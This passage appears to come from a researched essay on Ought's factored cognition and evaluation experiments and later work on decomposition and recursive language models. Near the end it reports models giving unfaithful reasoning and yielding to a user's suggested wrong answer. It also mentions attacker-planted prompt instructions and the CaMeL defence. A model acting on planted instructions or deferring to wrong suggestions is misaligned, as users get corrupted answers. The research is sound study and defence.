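The obvious remedy is to show each person only one workspace from any tree. A tree could then have no more workspaces than there are people, so the 195 assignments would have needed 195 participants. In a session with ten people and five trees, everyone would run out of work after five turns, or seven and a half minutes. More trees would keep people busy, but each tree would still be limited to ten workspaces.

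A looser rule could bar participants only from the parent, children and siblings of workspaces they have seen. This would need fewer people and would stop participants from carrying over the most useful memories, although they could still learn a lot from distant parts of the same tree. Ought considered eventually having the system itself choose which workspace to show each participant, by answering questions like "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" Whoever answers would need to know what user #312 has already seen, so that history would also have to stay behind pointers.

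In Relay, Goldhaber added a page where players could see which problems they had worked on and follow later progress. The page was useful because Relay's players all saw the full problem, but it would leak information in a test of isolation.

### Chat, strategies and shared skill

The chat and the shared strategy document from the Mosaic sessions could both help people improve without telling them anything about the text they were working on. One simple test of whether a remark conveys skill or task content is whether it would help with a passage that nobody has seen yet. "Find the relevant paragraph before you interpret it" would help with almost any passage, while "The whale passage is meant ironically" helps with only that passage and could settle several sub-questions at once.

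Some knowledge is harder to classify. A group that practises on SAT questions every week may learn that wrong answers are often true statements that don't answer the question. This applies to more than one passage, but it won't help much with investing $100,000. Ought later found the same problem with questions about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, where many of the participants' strategies were too specific to the rules of the game and this kind of text to be useful elsewhere.

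Stuhlmüller confirmed that the early participants also knew what amplification was and what problem it was supposed to solve. People who know how such trees work are probably better at guessing a parent question from a sub-question, even though that knowledge includes nothing about the passages.

Ought could have kept the chat closed during sessions and discussed strategy afterwards, using only finished trees. New passages every week would then have made anything participants remembered about earlier tasks harmless. But feedback would have been slower, which mattered because participants suggested most of Mosaic's improvements. A problem that someone noticed in the first ten minutes might have spoiled the rest of the hour. Alternatively, Ought could have copied the chat into every workspace. The record would then have been complete, but everyone would have had to read the whole chat, including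 any remarks about other people's passages.

The strategy document also lets people say more in fewer words. If everybody knows a 200-word procedure as "paragraph check", a worker can request all of it with two words. The request stays well below a character limit, but only someone who has read the document can understand it. A permanent link to the document in each workspace would make the record complete. To find out whether the document contains the group's skill, Ought could have given it to newcomers and compared their results on new passages with those of the regular participants. This would have required recruiting a second group and running extra sessions.

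### Oracles and stored actions

Mosaic's oracles could leak more than ordinary workers because they started with the full background, while an ordinary worker knows only what she has picked up. If the main question is what an author thinks of a harbour, and a worker asks an oracle which paragraph mentions it, the oracle might answer, "Paragraph 4, where he admits that he was afraid of it." The second half answers the main question. An ordinary worker might also have quoted the author's fear, but the oracle knows that it matters because she has read the whole text and the main question.

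The leak can be much smaller than this. If three paragraphs mention the harbour and the oracle names only the important one, she has made a judgment that the other participants in the tree were supposed to make. Requiring her to list every paragraph that mentions it would prevent this, but the others would then have to work out which one matters, so she would save them less time.

Ought could also have had ordinary workers re-answer a sample of the oracles' sub-questions. If the answers differed, an oracle had probably used knowledge that wasn't in the tree. Ought later considered a more demanding check, in which an adversary chooses which parts of the tree people have to work out in full. The adversary wins by finding a part that they can't decompose. This uses people's time where a failure is most likely, but someone has to play the adversary. Ought noted that this was already close to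 having groups evaluate answers instead of producing them.

Patchwork's cache can preserve a leak long after the worker responsible has left. Suppose a worker has read the chapter about Margaret's debts in another workspace. She is then asked "Is there a reason in #1 for what happens in #2?" and replies "Yes" without opening either pointer, though nothing in her context supports that answer. Patchwork will reuse her answer when the same question is asked about any other two pieces of text, and later workers will see nothing unusual in it.

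Mosaic's group sessions avoided this because the app had no cache. Patchwork's users can start the program with a database file, so stored actions can presumably outlast the session.

A fresh worker could check each new action before the program stores it. She would see the same context but know nothing about the rest of the tree, and in the Margaret example she would probably open both pointers before answering. If she chose a different action, the program could leave the context uncached. With this check, the seven stored actions that count a list would take 14 human actions instead of seven. The extra work is worthwhile when the program will reuse those actions hundreds of times, but not for questions about novels, where most contexts never come up again.

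## Later tests with human judges and language models

In March 2019, Ought switched from having groups of people answer questions to having them choose between answers that somebody else had written, which it called factored evaluation. In Ought's example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant says whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

Ought made the change for several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, rebuilding them from small pieces has little point. Ought's early trials had also shown that producing answers to any interesting question takes an extremely large tree. Finally, a machine learning model never copies people's demonstrations perfectly, and the demonstrations alone don't show which deviations are harmful. Developers can instead train the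 model on choices between two answers, which identify the worse one.

### Judges who could read 650 characters

The new experiments needed judges who knew less than the experts, so Ought let only the experts read the text. Stuhlmüller explained the procedure in a June 2019 talk, using an article about Project Habakkuk, a British Second World War plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The judge decides whether the plan could have worked. One expert, who tries to be as accurate and honest as possible, answers that the approach had fundamental problems. The other, who wins if the judge accepts a wrong answer, claims that the plan could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

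Both answers sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article. The judge can ask for the best argument for one of them, and may hear that the presenters of the television show *MythBusters* built a boat out of the same material. She can then ask whether the presenters thought the method would work at full size. The experts reply with quotes from the article. According to one, the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The judge can now choose between the two replies without knowing anything else about the project.

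Each sub-question started a new contest between two expert answers, with a different judge. By October 2019 Ought was using album reviews, and each judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Nobody could lie about a quote or its position in the review, so judges could trust both.

These trees also grew quickly. If every judge asks all six questions, three levels of sub-questions take 259 judges, including the one at the top. In response to the unfinished tree with 195 assignments, Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore a single path and concede the rest. Three levels then take four judges, but this version tests them only on the path the experts picked.

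More than 60 people worked on the experiments for a combined total of over 150 hours a week, so Ought collected more hours in one week than in all its 2018 trials. It still hadn't shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants tried to win, but this didn't work well, so it decided that its own staff should develop the strategies and test them on small trees first. One idea was for the judge always to ask the experts how to compare the answers and then follow the procedure they gave her. Another was for the experts to set out a complete argument for each answer before anyone judged it.

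### Whether pointers survived in Mosaic2

Ought had designed Mosaic for producing answers, which made it awkward for evaluating them. It therefore started work on Mosaic2, an app in which a team could set up either kind of experiment, or a debate, without writing new software. Mosaic2 was still unfinished in October 2019. Ought's announcement doesn't mention pointers, so it is unclear whether the app kept them. The general scheme allowed for something similar, in which a judge would get a compact representation of an answer that was too long to read and could inspect parts of it as needed.

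The album-review experiments had less need for pointers because the experts found the relevant passages. In Mosaic, a worker with a pointer to the text can open it and read on. A judge with 650 characters sees only what the experts quote. She has some protection because the honest expert wants to quote whatever exposes the wrong answer, but that protection depends on the evidence fitting into a short quote, and Ought's next experiment showed that it often doesn't.

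### Arguments about film reviews

In the experiment Ought published in January 2020, its staff acted as the experts. They read reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each one, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

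Each judge saw one step at a time. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotes and estimated how likely the sub-claim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. This second group relied on sub-claims whose evidence they couldn't see, much as a Patchwork worker might use an answer without opening it. Ought accepted an argument only if every step passed.

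Ought also made a short version of each argument, in which quotes supported the main claim directly and there was only one step to judge. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, of which 1,552 concern the long version. (Another 826 come from the check described earlier, in which people saw only the claim and did no better than chance.)

The judges did notice faults in the long arguments. For each step, Ought looked at the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates, the value that about a quarter of them fell below. Nine of the 25 false claims had a step where this value was under 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. If true and false claims were equally likely to have such a step, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Ought explored the data in several ways without fixing its analysis in advance.

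Turning the estimates into verdicts was harder. Ought tried different rules for when a step should pass, and the results depended heavily on which one it used.

| A step passes if | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1st percentile is above 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| The 25th percentile is above 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
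| The median is above 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and with only 49 claims, 59% is not convincingly better. The strictest rule gives each judge something close to a veto, though it looks much more successful. A step had seven or eight judges on average, so the 1st percentile is almost the lowest estimate anyone gave. For a typical long argument to pass, nearly all of its about 32 estimates had to be above 29%. Only one false claim passed, but only nine of the 24 true ones did.

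Ought had expected to smooth out occasional mistakes by combining estimates, but judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false.

Longer arguments did not clearly help. When Ought chose the best rule for each version after seeing the data, 69% of verdicts were correct for the long version and 65% for the short one. Ought said it couldn't tell from its results whether this difference was significant. Some judges of the long version could also see up to 600 characters of evidence and rebuttals instead of 400, which gave them an advantage. The experiment therefore provides little support for what Ought most wanted to show, that a group gets better answers by adding levels.

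Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the middle rule, although the table's figures imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked that some key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer calls the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", but he or she means immature adults, one of whom is a college graduate. The clues to their age are scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't easily fit them into a 200-character rebuttal.

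Short quotes also made some true claims hard to support. One reviewer describes at length how a decent woman suffers small insults until she finally snaps. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence is much evidence of its quality, as with the letter in the earlier book example. Judges wrongly rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a convincing small tree, and Ought expected larger trees to help. Mistakes by experts contributed to eight of the 12, and Ought could reduce those by having more people review the claims and arguments.

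The judges were not perfectly isolated either. Ought had a limited pool of participants, so many of them judged several steps of the same argument. Ought avoided this where scheduling allowed and showed each person only the long or the short version. It also asked participants whether they had relevant knowledge from other steps and excluded the judgments of those who said they did, but this depends on people noticing what influenced them.

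Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, even for arguments with one to five steps. It doubted that the results would apply to a broad range of claims, because its own employees had chosen claims that suited two-level arguments. It hoped that trees with five levels would eventually let people evaluate claims about entire collections of books.

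Ought says it stopped the experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that first helped people make forecasts and later helped researchers review scientific papers. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said that when an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the task was still too complicated or the method didn't work. It also said that its findings had seemed brittle and "highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and that choosing a suitable task had been about as difficult as choosing the method.

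### Workers without a memory

Language models can now do the work of Ought's participants. Each separate call to a model uses only the text the program supplies and what the model learned in training. A call has no access to another workspace unless the program includes it, which removes one of the routes by which information leaked between people. The wording of a sub-question can still reveal the main question. If a novel is famous, the model may also be able to answer a question about its plot, such as why a character sells her house, from training alone.

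Ought gave an example of such a tree for the question "Was this a double-blind study?" One branch covers whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting, which leads to the question of whether there was a placebo. At the bottom, a model gets one paragraph and answers "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" It might reply with a confidence level and the most relevant phrases. People can easily check such a small, clear task, but in this example a person had already worked out how to split the question.

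In September 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a Python library for writing and debugging programs of this kind, and a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*. Ordinary code could now arrange the calls to language models, so Ought no longer needed to find a free participant for every sub-question.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model answer each sub-question in a separate context. They measured whether its written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. Ought had isolated its workers for a similar reason, and the paper cites Ought's work from 2018 and 2022.

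In their method, the model first lists sub-questions, which can refer to each other's answers, as `$a1` does in Patchwork. Separate calls answer the sub-questions that don't depend on other answers. The model then replaces the references with the answers and continues until it has enough information to answer the main question. Unlike Patchwork's pointers, these references don't let the model pass on an answer without reading it.

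Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a relative of the language model Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It answered 81.8% correctly with separate contexts, compared with 86.0% when it reasoned step by step in one context. But with separate contexts, its answers depended more on the written reasoning. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% with a single context.

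They also added a message in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points for ordinary step-by-step reasoning but only 9.2 points with separate contexts. The smaller drop remained perhaps because the model saw the user's message when it wrote the sub-questions and when it chose the final answer. When the model wrote the same kind of sub-questions and answers in one context, accuracy fell by 29.1 points. Splitting the question therefore protected the model from the suggestion only when the contexts were kept apart.

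Isolation also caused some failures. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then asked the same sub-question again. In another test of bias, where the correct answer to every example was "A", the three methods gave similar results. The researchers tested only one model, and they could measure faithfulness only indirectly because they could not see the model's actual reasoning.

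### A prompt held in a variable

A recursive language model handles long texts much as a pointer-based workspace does. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) doesn't mention Ought in its discussion of related work, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. The researchers wanted to get around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. GPT-5's limit is 272,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and its answers get worse well before the text reaches that length.

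The program stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and a short extract from the beginning. It writes code to search the prompt, print part of it or cut it into pieces, and the code can call another model on each piece. The results go into new variables. If the code prints a long text, the main model receives only a shortened version. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to its context, GPT-5 could take 136 turns before reaching its limit, however long the prompt was.

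The main model can also write a loop that sends each of 2,000 passages to a separate call, whereas a Patchwork worker types each `ask` herself unless the cache can repeat it. Zhang and colleagues consider such loops essential. They criticise designs in which a model has to write out every request, including the sub-agents in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, because how much the model can write then limits the number of requests.

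*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier design that is closer to Patchwork's separate workspaces. A model can start a new programming session for each sub-task. The new session shares no variables with its parent. It receives only the values that the parent passes to it, and returns an answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of handling long prompts with GPT-5. The table below gives each method's score out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

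| Method | Research questions on 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling and counting (131,000 tokens) | Comparing pairs of items (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the prompt | 0 (prompt too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| A model summarises the text repeatedly | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Prompt in a variable, no further calls | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
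| Prompt in a variable, with further calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The last two rows separate the effect of the variable from that of the extra calls, which Ought's 2018 trials did not do. On the research questions, nearly all of the gain comes from the variable, because each answer depends on a few documents that the main model can search for. In the counting task, almost every item matters and has to be labelled by meaning. Code alone can only look for keywords, and it scores lower than GPT-5 does when it reads everything. Extra calls that read the items raise the score to 56. Summaries fail almost completely when the model has to compare pairs of items, because a detail that looks unimportant in one item may matter for another.

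Storing documents in a file can work as well as storing them in a variable. OpenCode, a programming assistant, scored 94.0 on the research questions when it could open the documents from a file, slightly more than the recursive model. But it scored only 4.8 on the pairs.

The recursive model's cost depends on the task. It averages $0.99 per research question, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, would cost $1.50 to $2.75 if it could read all the documents. On the counting task, the recursive model costs three times as much as GPT-5 alone. The typical run is cheaper than a direct call, but a few runs in which the model has difficulty raise the average. The researchers leave runaway costs to future work. Ought had planned to prevent them with budgets that shrink at every level.

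Deeper trees helped GPT-5 on the pairs task, where its score rose from 58.0 with one level of calls to 76.0 with three. They helped Qwen3-Coder, an open model, less, and its counting score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and with more levels it made them in the lower calls too. Ought had seen a similar risk in plain recursion.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model can find a good way to split a problem, which was Ought's main question about people. On a set of difficult reasoning problems made up of connected parts, GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. With hints on how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6%. In mathematics, recursion without hints reduced the success rate from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%. The model could evidently carry out some useful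 decompositions that it did not come up with itself.

Training may help with this. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 selected records of a larger model working recursively. The small model's scores improved by a median of 28% across four tasks, although the records came from unrelated work. Ought had hoped to train models on records of its participants in the same way.

These results concern capacity and cost, and they don't show that a task can succeed when nobody sees the whole of it. The main model works on the question from beginning to end and can print any part of the prompt, so it may read instructions that an attacker has planted there.

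*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model plans from the user's request and another, which can't use tools, processes the untrusted text. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in a standard test, with comparable performance on the tasks. Instructions hidden in an e-mail can't change a plan made without reading it. Patchwork could reuse a choice made while a pointer was locked for the same reason, since the choice didn't depend on the pointer's contents. A false statement in the e-mail could presumably still end up in the answer, as "Sydney" did in the chain of questions about Australia's capital.
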